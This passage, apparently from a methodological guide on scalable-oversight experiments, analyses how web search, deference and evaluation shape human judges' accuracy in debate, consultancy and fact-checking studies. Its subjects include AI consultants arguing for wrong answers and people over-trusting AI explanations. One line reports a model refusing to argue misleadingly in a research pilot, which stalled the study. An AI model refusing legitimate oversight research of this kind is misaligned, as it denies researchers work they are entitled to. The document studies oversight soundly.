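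They wanted the logs as training data for an AI model, for which a general impression of quality may be enough, but an audit needs error rates. The software also applies the "reading" label to any text on the screen. In their printed example, a participant searches for the two Lojban words that distinguish the answer options, and the results page already defines one of them as crying out or howling. The log doesn't show whether the participant read that definition.

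Current models read screens much better than GPT-4o-mini did, so a new attempt would probably succeed more often. The experimenter should still test the software, for example on 60 recordings made by colleagues who deliberately break a rule in 30 of them. If the software finds all 30 violations, it probably misses fewer than one in ten similar violations.

### Handling suspected violations

The experimenter should decide what counts as a violation before she sees any results, and register the rule publicly. Recchia and colleagues did this for their first study, excluding people who averaged under two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension questions. A rule about lookup could be just as concrete. For example, it could count a recorded visit to a banned site or a correct answer to a trap question as a violation. Two people should review each suspected case without knowing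 which group the judge was in or whether her verdict was correct.

A high score alone should never be grounds for excluding a judge. The two high scorers whom Bowman and colleagues excluded may well have been honest, and many people who cheat don't score highly. In Clifford and Jerit's online panel, people who admitted looking up answers scored lower than the others, presumably because people who know the least have the most reason to do so.

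Excluding proven violators can also bias a comparison. Suppose the weakest judges in the group without AI help look up answers, while similar judges in the debate group rely on the debate. Removing the violators then takes the weakest judges out of only the group without help, which makes debate look less useful than it is. The main analysis should therefore keep all judges in their assigned groups, and a second analysis should leave out the suspected cases. If judges gave an answer before the protocol began, a third analysis can replace each suspect final answer with that first one. A conclusion that holds in all three is fairly safe from the violations the experimenter detected, but not from those she missed.

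The experimenter should still pay judges she suspects of breaking the rules, as Xu and Malkin did. Some of them will be innocent, and judges who fear losing their pay are less likely to admit breaking the rules.

### What a paper should report

Xu and Malkin complain that most papers say little about how the researchers checked their data. A paper on an oversight experiment with human judges should give:

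- the exact wording of the rule about sources, including AI-written answers, and which groups it applied to
- where and when the researchers recruited judges, how they paid them, and whether correct answers earned more
- whether judges worked remotely or under supervision, and on whose computers
- any comprehension questions about the rule, and how many judges failed them
- what the researchers recorded, how much of it someone reviewed, and how they chose that part
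- the precision and recall of any automatic detection, measured on recordings that people had checked by hand
- the results of any trap questions, separately for each group
- the wording of any question about lookup or AI use afterwards, and how many judges in each group admitted it
- the criteria for a suspected violation, when the researchers fixed them, and the number of cases in each group
- the main results with and without those cases
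- the search logs, with personal details removed, or the reason for withholding them

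## Separating lookup from evaluation in a finished study

Few papers report everything on that list, so readers usually have to work out how much of a score came from lookup, deference or evaluation. The second study by Recchia and colleagues is good for practising this because its judges could search the web, it had a search-only group, and it gives enough figures to test several explanations against each other.

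Each of the 106 judges answered 48 two-option questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, a judge first rated how likely each option was to be correct. She then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and rated the options again. After her 20 minutes of online research, she rated them a third time. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, nine in each subject, so the deference benchmark is 0.75.

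About half of the judges, chosen at random, received six research guidelines with each answer. GPT-4 wrote these too. Each was a question worth looking into, such as what *klaku* means in Lojban, with a note on its priority. The ten people in the search-only group answered the same 48 questions.

| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, then search | about 53 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
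| Model's answer and guidelines, then search | about 53 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Search only | 10 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Accepting every answer | none needed | 0.75 | 0 |

The guidelines made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.19). Scores varied little within each group, so the estimate is fairly precise. The 95% interval for the guidelines' effect runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1, so they can't have helped much on these questions.

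The guidelines may even have done harm. Among the 67 people in the first wave, judges with guidelines scored 0.72 and judges without them scored 0.74 (p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers. But experts who reviewed the guidelines for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Better guidelines might have worked better, and Recchia and colleagues write that little can be concluded from their null results about scalable oversight in general.

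### What ten searchers can show

The search-only result appears in the extended version of the paper but not in the conference proceedings. The three nearly equal scores don't prove that the model's answer gave judges nothing beyond what a search engine did.

Ten people can't prove that. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of their average is 0.12/√10, or 0.038. For a sample of ten, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way:

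0.73 ± 2.26 × 0.038 = 0.64 to 0.82

The difference between these ten and the judges who saw the model's answer without guidelines is just as uncertain. Seeing the answer could have added nearly 10 points to a searcher's accuracy or cost her nearly 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 4 points, the researchers would have needed about 80 people in the search-only group. (The interval also applies only to these 48 questions. Another set would add uncertainty of its own.)

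The researchers also did not assign the ten at random. They recruited them separately, and the group was not part of their preregistered plan. Of the study's 116 participants, 16 had professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. If a few of the ten had such experience, the group may have started with an advantage.

The ten may also have searched some months later than most of the 106 judges, with a slightly different search engine. A printed example of a screen recording, probably from one of the ten, shows search suggestions for a film released in 2024. The first wave's instructions mention a link sent on 30 November and forbid the use of Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed in February 2024.

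People can score about 0.73 on these questions without seeing the model's argument, so a judge's score of 0.74 is no evidence that she evaluated that argument. Anyone who thinks she did needs other evidence to show it.

### Equal averages, unequal spreads

Accepting every answer, searching alone, and searching after reading the answer all give an average score of about three in four. These strategies can't be distinguished by their averages, but the standard deviations can help.

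If every judge had a 74% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 0.063, or three questions out of 48. The judges who saw the model's answer without guidelines had a standard deviation of only 0.04, or two questions. Scores can bunch this closely if nearly everyone gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong. Deferring to the model produces this pattern, because everyone who defers is right on the same 36 questions. Large differences in difficulty between questions could also produce it, so the small spread isn't conclusive evidence of deference.

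The searchers' scores varied far more than chance would explain. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 judges who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others got 24 and 28, lower than 98% of those judges. The remaining six must have averaged about 74%. If the groups had been alike, there would have been less than a 1% chance that the two best scorers among all 116 people were both searchers.

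Ten people are too few to compare the averages, but enough to show a difference in spread. The simplest explanation is that seeing the model's answer pulled everyone towards the model's score. This raised weak searchers' scores and lowered those of strong searchers, who could have done better alone. But the researchers had not randomised the ten, so the wider spread could also have come from a more mixed group of people.

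In the toy model, people who find 46% of the answers online and guess the rest score 0.73. If they accepted GPT-4's answer instead of guessing, they would score 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.75, or about 0.87. The judges who had both GPT-4's answer and a browser scored only 0.74, so they gained almost nothing from combining the two. Either the searchers and GPT-4 tended to fail on the same questions, or judges who had read a wrong answer stopped finding the evidence against it.

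### What the three ratings separate

The three ratings cover three groups of a four-group comparison. A judge gives her first rating with neither the model's answer nor search, her second with the answer alone, and her third with both. The ten searchers supply the fourth group, which has search but not the answer.

Recchia and colleagues analyse the ratings as log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the judge gives to an option. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10, and 99% has 4.60. The table shows the average log-odds for the correct answer. The middle row is approximate because it comes from subtracting their statistical model's estimate of the effect of searching.

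| Rating | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model's answer | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| After reading it | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| After searching | 1.31 | 1.15 |

Without guidelines, reading the answer raised the average by 0.40, and searching raised it by another 0.77, about two-thirds of the total improvement. With guidelines, searching added only 0.56, so if the guidelines did harm, it happened during the search.

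That last difference is less certain than it looks. In the statistical model, judges with guidelines improved significantly less from the first rating to the third (p = 0.010). The main test, a simple comparison using one average per judge, gives p = 0.09. The main test is safer here because the model doesn't account for some judges gaining more from research than others.

The larger problem is that average log-odds reward confidence as well as knowledge. A judge who puts 75% on GPT-4's answer every time averages

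0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 0.55

which is almost exactly where the judges without guidelines stood after reading the answer. If she then learned nothing from her research but raised her confidence to 93% on every question, her average would rise to about 1.3. This is where they finished. A judge who put 99% on all of GPT-4's answers would have averaged 2.30 and beaten both groups easily. (The logarithmic score in the debates about hidden stories doesn't have this flaw, since someone who is right 75% of the time maximises it by saying 75%.)

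The judges did learn something, however. Recchia and colleagues report that they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Without guidelines, the gap was 0.72. Let *r* be the average move towards a right answer and *w* the average move towards a wrong one. Then

*r* − *w* = 0.72

0.75*r* − 0.25*w* = 1.17

which gives an *r* of about 1.98 and a *w* of about 1.26. A judge who started undecided and moved by these amounts would end up 88% confident in GPT-4's right answers and 78% confident in its wrong ones. The judges could tell the two apart to some extent, but just over half of their total improvement is what they would have got by moving 1.26 towards every answer, whether right or wrong.

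### Growing more confident in wrong answers

In both groups, judges became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading them, and more confident still after doing the research that was supposed to check them. The first increase is reasonable, because a judge who knows that a model is usually right should become more confident in its answer, even though that answer will sometimes be wrong.

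The second rise is harder to defend. If a judge looks for evidence against an answer and finds none, she should become a little more confident in it, even if it is wrong. But her research should also expose some of the other wrong answers and make her much less confident in those. Probability theory implies that if she weighs what she finds correctly, her log-odds for the wrong answers can't rise when averaged over all of them.

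Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. The judges' explanations make this plausible. One wrote that nothing she had found disputed the AI's answer, so she could only conclude that it was correct. Another checked whether each guideline led to something consistent with the answer, and found that it did. A wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements, so a judge who confirms them one by one may become more confident in the conclusion without having tested the faulty step.

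*The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 study, describes a similar habit among people searching with a chatbot. Although 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, many still relied on the chatbot too much. They treated one agreeing source as enough, and some checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot.

Some of the second rise may be delayed deference to the AI rather than confirmation bias. One judge said she had understood too little of what she found to decide a legal question, so she leaned towards the AI because it is right more often than not. If many judges held back at the second rating because they expected to check the answer, then gave up and deferred to the AI, their confidence would rise after searching even if they had found nothing.

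The pages that judges found may also have misled them. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching for a false news story can increase belief in it by about 20%, mainly among people whose search engines returned lower-quality information. No AI had recommended those stories. By contrast, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that 104 people rated misleading videos less credible after searching, and the average rating of the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But rebuttals of a well-known falsehood are probably easier to find than a page explaining why GPT-4 has misapplied a rule of evidence.

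### The missing breakdowns

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the ten searchers did on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Suppose they got 60% of those right, while judges who had seen the wrong answer got 30%. Reading the answer would have made judges miss half of the errors they could have caught. If the searchers also got only 30%, hard questions or misleading web pages would explain the judges' low score, rather than GPT-4's answer. Both cases are compatible with the searchers' overall score of 0.73.

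Neither version of the paper reports this figure. The table lists it with four others that would help.

| Breakdown | What it would show | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|
| Search-only accuracy where the model was wrong | Whether the model's wrong answers misled people who could search | No |
| Accuracy of the other judges on the same questions | How many of the model's errors they caught | Only as a graph, in the extended version |
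| Accuracy after reading the answer but before searching | Whether searching changed verdicts or only confidence | No, only log-odds |
| Accuracy by subject | Whether the Lojban questions, which a dictionary can settle, behaved differently | No |
| Share of questions on which judges found a page with the answer | How much of the score was lookup | No, although judges recorded their screens |

The extended version gives no figures for the second row, stating only that the guidelines made no significant difference where GPT-4 was wrong. The overall score of 0.74 only loosely limits what those figures could be. Judges would reach it by getting 90% right where the model was right and 26% right where it was wrong, or by getting 80% and 56% right, respectively. The narrow spread of scores and the average move towards wrong answers both suggest that the actual figures are closer to the first pair.

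The published paper by Recchia and colleagues links to their code and data. If the files include data for the ten searchers, anyone could calculate the first figure in a few minutes. It would be based on only 120 judgments by ten people, so it could reveal a difference of 30 points but probably not one of 10.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, makes this kind of comparison between people who saw an AI's suggestions and a control group who saw none. On the questions the AI got wrong, the control group made the wrong choice significantly less often, which is good evidence that the suggestions caused some of the errors. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) has a design that would suit oversight research well. It randomly assigns people to answer questions from videos alone, with a helpful AI assistant, or with an assistant that is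 helpful for two rounds and gives plausible wrong answers in the third. The videos-only group serves the same purpose as a search-only group, and random assignment avoids the main weakness of the ten searchers.

### The study without web access

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, judges had no web access and scored 0.71, while the model scored 0.75. In their second study, judges had a browser and came within a point or two of the model. This doesn't show that the browser helped, because the second study also had better-paid judges, a stronger model, written answers instead of a conversation, and far more time per question.

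In the first study, judges' confidence ratings moved 1.51 towards the model's answer when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong, a gap of 0.71. In the second study, where judges had web access, the ratings without guidelines moved about 1.98 and 1.26, a gap of 0.72. Judges with web access moved further towards the model's answers but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the studies differ in many other ways, this is only a hint that searching did not mainly help judges to evaluate.

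### Rereading a published study

A reader can treat any published experiment with human judges in much the same way.

1. Find the access rule for each group. It is often only in the instructions to participants, which may be in an appendix or a longer version of the paper. If the paper gives no rule and the judges worked remotely, it is safest to assume that some of them searched.

2. Look for the search-only score and work out its interval, which for a group average is roughly two standard errors either way (a little more for a very small group). Check whether the researchers assigned people to the group at random. If there was no such group, searching for a few of the printed example questions will at least show how easy lookup was.

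3. Work out the deference benchmark. Even if the experimenter assigned the consultant's answer at random, it is worth finding out how accurate the model is when someone asks it directly, because a real supervisor could use that answer.

4. Find the results where the model was wrong, and compare them with those of people who did not see its answer on the same questions. If the paper gives only a total, try a few combinations of accuracy on right and wrong answers that would produce it. If they include both a judge who catches most errors and one who catches hardly any, the total says little about oversight.

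5. State the strongest conclusion that survives. It should name the kind of question, what judges could consult, and the comparison that supports it.

One might conclude from the second study by Recchia and colleagues that GPT-4's research guidelines added at most a point or so to the accuracy of people who had read its answer and could search. These people, who were given reworded questions about law and surgery and new ones about Lojban, did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The study doesn't show whether reading the answer helped or hurt them.

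The same steps change how one reads the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, who banned outside sources and asked each judge the question before and after the debate. Without any debate, five AI models each answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly. That range is the deference benchmark, the score a person would get by accepting one model's answers, and it is far above the 57.6% scored by people who read a debate.

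Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions. People who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. Reading a short debate probably did make non-experts more accurate on the question debated, though still much less accurate than a good model. This improvement can still matter for oversight, because debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether to trust the model's own answer. An experimenter could test debate on such cases by choosing questions that the model often gets wrong.

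## Testing whether search helps judges check a model

Judges who are allowed to search don't always do so, and searching doesn't always make them more accurate. An experimenter who allows search therefore needs to know how often judges searched, what they searched for, and whether searching improved their verdicts.

### Access without use

The 2024 NYU pilots with Python questions show that judges may rarely use web search even when they have it. Each pilot had five judges, who had all worked on the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues. Each judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, for a total of 20 sessions per pilot. The judges had Bing beside the code throughout, but they visited an average of 0.95 websites per session in the first pilot and 0.7 in the second, or about 19 and 14 visits in all.

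These figures are weak evidence about whether search can help, because the judges seldom needed it. The researchers wanted AI systems that could exploit a non-programmer's ignorance. If they had succeeded, judges would often have believed a consultant who argued for the wrong output, but accuracy in consultancy was high. GPT-4 Turbo argued too weakly for wrong answers on easy functions, and on the harder functions of the second pilot, Claude 3 Opus made many mistakes whichever side it argued. Claude also refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. The researcher who wrote the postmortem concluded that the setting was invalid, and dropped the project without counting the result against debate.

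One reader of the postmortem doubted that these judges were typical of the people who would one day judge debates between superhuman systems. The same reader suggested that judges ask both AIs what to look up. This tactic suits the Python questions, but on a question like the warfarin one, an honest debater would send the judge straight to a page with the answer. Experimenters who encourage the tactic should therefore record who suggested each search.

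People in larger and more recent studies search more, but not always when it matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were wrong half the time. Every answer came with links, and the page had a Google search panel. People who saw the plain answers clicked a link on an estimated 56% of questions and searched on an estimated 34%. They did not check significantly more often when the AI was wrong, and they accepted about half of its wrong answers.

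Another group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning. They checked much less, clicking links on 32% of questions and searching on 25%, but their accuracy was almost the same (64.6% against 65.7%). Either the scores made up for the reduced checking, or the checking had done little to improve accuracy.

*The Decision to Verify* logged the pages that 199 people visited while they answered six questions alongside a chatbot that was wrong on three. The researchers chose questions on which ordinary search results tend to mislead, such as which country has the most forest per person. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Those who consulted more AI sources, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, tended to be more accurate, but visiting more ordinary web pages made no detectable difference.

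People in that study rarely followed up the chatbot's own evidence. Only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. The researchers had also provided a "Web Search" button that searched for the question itself, which steers people towards lookup. Low use of references seems to be common. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

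Comparing the questions on which people searched with those on which they didn't can be misleading. People probably search more when a question is hard, and they also get hard questions wrong more often, so search may look useless even when it helps. Randomly deciding who may search avoids this problem. If access to search raises accuracy by 3 points, and judges use it on 30% of questions, the gain on those questions is 3/0.3, or 10 points. (This assumes that a search box makes no difference when the judge ignores it.)

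### Adding AI-selected evidence to a rater's own search

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind is one of the largest on how people use evidence to supervise an AI. Its raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, for which specially trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct verdicts. Every rater could research the sentence online, including those the researchers call "unassisted". The study therefore shows how much an AI assistant helps people who can already search, but it can't show how much search itself helps, because no group worked without it.

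The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It broke the sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, picked out word-for-word quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence implied, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict from the rest. The assistant's confidence was the share of those remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

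On the full set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual unassisted raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. These sentences are the interesting ones for oversight because people could still add something to the assistant's judgments.

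Jain and colleagues then divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had only its own research, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table gives individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The last figure is calculated from the other results.

| What raters saw besides their own research | All 280 | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
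|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(A caption in the paper gives the first figure as 69.3%, which would make the gain from evidence 4 points instead of 6. The appendices give 67.3%, and only that figure fits the split.)

Evidence helped raters on sentences where the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts improved raters' judgments further where the assistant was right, but made them far worse where it was wrong, and much worse than those of people with no help. The overall score of 69.8% combines both kinds of sentence, so it doesn't show either effect.

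The evidence also helped mostly in cases where the assistant was right, although people hadn't seen its verdict. Accuracy rose by 8 points in those cases, which accounts for nearly 5 of the 6 points gained overall. The 2.5-point rise in cases where it was wrong could easily be chance, so the evidence did not clearly help people to correct the assistant. The evidence also slowed people down, as every form of help did.

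The assistant's raw search results did not detectably help raters. Those who saw the results without the selected quotations scored 68.7%, although they spent longer on each sentence than any other group. The benefit seems to have come from selecting relevant passages, since raters could already run their own searches.

One of the ten groups saw a simple form of debate, in which one full output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't. These raters scored 64.9%, not significantly different from people with no help. They did not rely too heavily on the assistant, but they gained nothing from it when it was right. Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides, and that raters faced twice as much text as in any other group and may have ignored it.

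The 6-point gain from evidence (p = .023) would not pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It is one of nine comparisons with the same unassisted group, so the corrected threshold would be about .006. Raters shown only evidence were also not significantly more accurate overall than raters who saw evidence with reasoning and verdicts. The finding that raters relied too much on the full output is much better supported (p < .001).

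The gain disappeared in a later wave, when raters from the same pool had more practice at checking facts. Their unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, slightly above what people with evidence had scored earlier. Showing them evidence made no significant difference, and showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004). The raters may have learned to find for themselves what the assistant had been selecting, or the weaker raters may have dropped out.

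Practice may also explain a good part of the study's main result, a 2-point gain in accuracy when raters saw evidence. If people decide the 280 sentences by majority vote and the assistant decides the rest, accuracy on the full set is 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw evidence. But the raters who saw evidence worked later, in a round open to people who had already taken part. In the last wave, unassisted raters reached 90.3% on this measure and raters with evidence reached 90.5%.

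Raters who could double their pay by getting at least 80% right were no more accurate overall. But on the sentences the assistant got wrong, unassisted raters' accuracy rose with the bonus, from about 61% to 67%. This gain was larger than the gain from evidence on the same sentences, though only just significant (p = .049). The bonus did not stop raters from trusting wrong verdicts when they saw the assistant's reasoning.

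These results are hard to apply to an oversight experiment, mainly because the raters were judging whether a claim was true. A rater who finds a page confirming that nitrogen acts as a fertiliser for algae has checked the model's claim and looked up the answer in one step. The study shows that people can use selected evidence to judge single statements, but not that they can use it to judge an argument whose conclusion no page states.

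### Passages and explanations

Controlled studies that compare source passages with AI explanations have found much the same. In the experiment by Si and colleagues described earlier, passages and explanations led to similar accuracy overall, but people who read a wrong explanation did far worse. The one clear advantage of explanations was speed. People took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages.

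Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's case for the claim next to its case against. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. People deferred less to ChatGPT when they saw both sides, but neither result was significantly better than reading the passages. In about a quarter of their written reasons, people said that the two sides agreed. ChatGPT sometimes couldn't make a case for the wrong side and revealed the right answer, a problem that also spoiled the NYU pilots.

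Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a similar comparison with newer models. Their 162 participants read facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what threatened the species. They marked each fact correct or incorrect, and about 30% were incorrect. A third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three paragraphs most relevant to the AI's answer, and a third had an AI's explanation.

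| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Errors caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The three kinds of help look about equally good on accuracy alone, where the differences are not significant. The last two rows are calculated from accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People with the explanation caught only about half as many errors as people with the paragraphs, but they made up for it by hardly ever rejecting a correct answer, since correct answers were more than twice as common as wrong ones.

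Two features of the design made the explanations look worse than they might elsewhere. First, Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, which made it closer to a consultant than a checker. Second, they excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the material, and recruited replacements where necessary, so the study tested the effect of using each kind of help, whereas a supervisor with access to the same paragraphs may never read them.

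Both studies support giving judges passages without a verdict if the aim is to catch errors. But in both, someone had already narrowed the search to reliable text, which judges on the open web have to find themselves.

### When searching increases false belief

Research on false news shows that searching can mislead people. Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, and searching increased belief in false articles in all five. In one, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article false, 17.6% changed their rating to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed theirs to false.

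Searching also tends to increase belief in true articles. In the fifth experiment, which randomly assigned people to search or not, searching raised belief in true articles by 15 points and in false ones by 11, so it made people more likely to believe articles in general but only slightly better at telling true from false. In the three experiments where people rated each article twice, belief in false articles rose by about 7 points and belief in true ones by only 2 to 5. Belief in true articles had less room to rise because it started higher. A smaller study, *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), found that correct verdicts on false items fell from 96% to 80% after searching, but this drop could be due to chance.

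The words people search for seem to greatly affect what they find. Aslett and colleagues found that 77% of searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site when people copied the headline or web address, compared with 21% when they didn't. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that didn't. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it mostly finds pages that support the article's view.

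Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, looked more closely at 765 of these searches. People who came to believe the false article had used more words from its headline in their queries, and kept doing so across searches. People who recognized it as false ran slightly more searches (1.8 versus 1.5) and got results from somewhat better sources. These are correlations, and people who already doubt an article may search differently as a result.

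Elsweiler and colleagues tested whether people can be taught to search better. They gave 200 people a false article and a search page, which in most cases had a tip at the top. The tips had no significant effect on the quality of the sources people found. Of those advised to use their own words, 55% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. The highest figure was 78%, among people advised to read all the results before writing a query, but each group had only about 40 people and the researchers did not test this difference.

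If a model has picked up a false claim from the web, pasting its words into a search engine may lead a judge back to the pages that contain it, much as pasting in a headline can. Copying the model's words isn't always a mistake, though. Irons and colleagues used the AI's answer as a search query to select three paragraphs from the original article, and people who read those paragraphs caught about four-fifths of the errors. The search covered only that article, so it couldn't return an unreliable page.

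### Telling claim checking from lookup

An experimenter who has saved the judges' queries and the pages they opened can sort the searches by what the judge was looking for and what the judge found.

| What the judge searched for | What the page contained | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| The question or its answer options | The answer | Lookup |
| A claim in the model's argument | Evidence about that claim only | Claim checking |
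| A claim in the model's argument | The answer as well | Unclear, and best counted separately |
| The question or its answer options | Background but no answer | Research of her own |

A simple first step is to count the words in each query that occur in the model's argument but not in the question. In the warfarin example, "warfarin cefalexin co-trimoxazole bleeding" contains no such words, while "CYP2C9 inhibitors" consists almost entirely of them. Elsweiler and colleagues used a related measure, the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It suits headlines better than debates, because a long argument makes the coefficient small whatever the judge types.

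Word counts will misclassify judges who paraphrase, so two people should also read a sample of the queries. They can't identify the cases in the third row of the table from the query alone, so they should code the pages too, without knowing the judge's verdict.

Judges' written reasons can reveal things about how they reached a verdict that search records can't. Si and colleagues asked people to explain each verdict, then examined the cases where people were right even though the model's explanation was wrong. Among people who saw only the explanation, 41% of these successes came from noticing that it contradicted itself, which is evaluation in the strict sense. Among people who also had the passages, 64% came from the passages and only 16% from contradictions. The second group was right somewhat more often (43% against 35%, which could be chance), but it had largely switched from spotting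 contradictions to using the passages. Experimenters who want to know whether judges still evaluate arguments when they have sources should look for this switch.

Experimenters can tell whether searching helped by asking the judge for one verdict after she reads the model's argument and another after she searches, then counting the changes separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on 25 of 100 questions. Before searching, the judge accepts 15 of the 25 wrong answers and 65 of the 75 right ones, so she judges 75 of the 100 answers correctly. After searching, she rejects 5 of the wrong answers she had accepted and 5 of the right ones, so her score is still 75.

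Her search helped in a way that the total doesn't show, because she abandoned a third of the wrong answers she had accepted and only 8% of the right ones. If searching had only made her more suspicious of everything, the two rates would have been about equal. She has become better at telling the model's errors from its correct answers, although she now rejects too many correct answers. Confidence ratings are also worth collecting, because a judge can become more sure of a wrong answer without changing her verdict, as many did in the second study by Recchia and colleagues.

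A judge who finds the answer by lookup will also abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, so researchers have to match each change of answer with the queries and pages that came before it. If most of the 5 corrected errors followed a page that gave the answer, the judge was good at searching. If most followed pages that only contradicted one of the model's premises, she was checking its argument.

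An experimenter could also plant errors that don't affect the answer, to distinguish judges who check the model's claims from those who look up the answer. The model would argue for the right answer but include one false, checkable statement, for instance that co-trimoxazole acts on a different enzyme. After the verdict, the experimenter would ask the judge whether any statement in the argument was false, and which one. A judge who had looked up the answer would have no particular reason to notice the error, while one who had checked the claims would often find it. Some arguments should contain no planted error, so that judges can't score well by always naming something. Judges shouldn't learn about this question until after their last verdict, because anyone who expects it will start checking claims they would otherwise have ignored.

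## Applying the results to real deployment

People who supervise AI systems at work usually have a browser, but the answers they need may not be on the web. People often conflate these two facts when they argue about whether an experiment is realistic. An experiment can match the overseer's tools without matching the questions she faces, or the reverse.

### The argument from realism

If working overseers can search, a closed-book experiment can understate how accurate they will be. It can also overstate how much a protocol such as debate will improve their accuracy, because lookup leaves fewer questions on which debate can help. A company deciding whether to pay for debate needs to know the size of that improvement.

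Researchers also have to check the premise for each job, because some organisations prefer their raters not to do their own research. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages in support of its answers. They wanted raters to judge accuracy from those passages, without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". They write that checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. An experiment with a supplied text is more realistic for raters who work this way than one with the open web.

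### The argument from unpublished answers

The opposing argument is that judges who are allowed to search the web will do better on exam questions than in the most important oversight work, because only the exam questions have published answers.

The error can be large. In the toy model's first example, judges who found 40% of the answers online scored 76%. In work where they can find only 5% of the answers, the same judges would score 62%.

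If judges can look up the answers, the problem is with the questions, and it doesn't justify banning search. Someone assessing an unpublished result can't look up the answer, but she still has textbooks, documentation and earlier papers. The experiment closest to her situation lets judges search but uses questions that a search doesn't settle. Such questions are hard to write and expire quickly, so banning search is a reasonable and easier substitute. But a ban also stops judges from checking claims, so its results may understate how well she would judge.

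The realism argument therefore applies to a company whose raters check everyday factual claims, and the opposing argument applies to a laboratory that wants to supervise AI systems doing original research. In either case, an experimenter needs an answer key, so she can only use questions whose answers somebody already knows or will soon know. Jain and colleagues expect good keys to become harder to get as AI improves, because experts' verdicts may stop being better than the AI's.

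### Sorting the work by what the web can supply

| What the web supplies | Example | What is left for the overseer | Most relevant experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | Rating a chatbot's claim about when a treaty took effect | Finding a reliable page and reading it correctly | Open web, with a search-only group |
| Checks on parts of the answer | Reviewing new code | Deciding whether the parts work together and do what the user wanted | Open web, with questions that a search doesn't settle |
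| Almost nothing | Assessing a new scientific result | Evaluating the argument, or finding some other test | The same, or a search ban |

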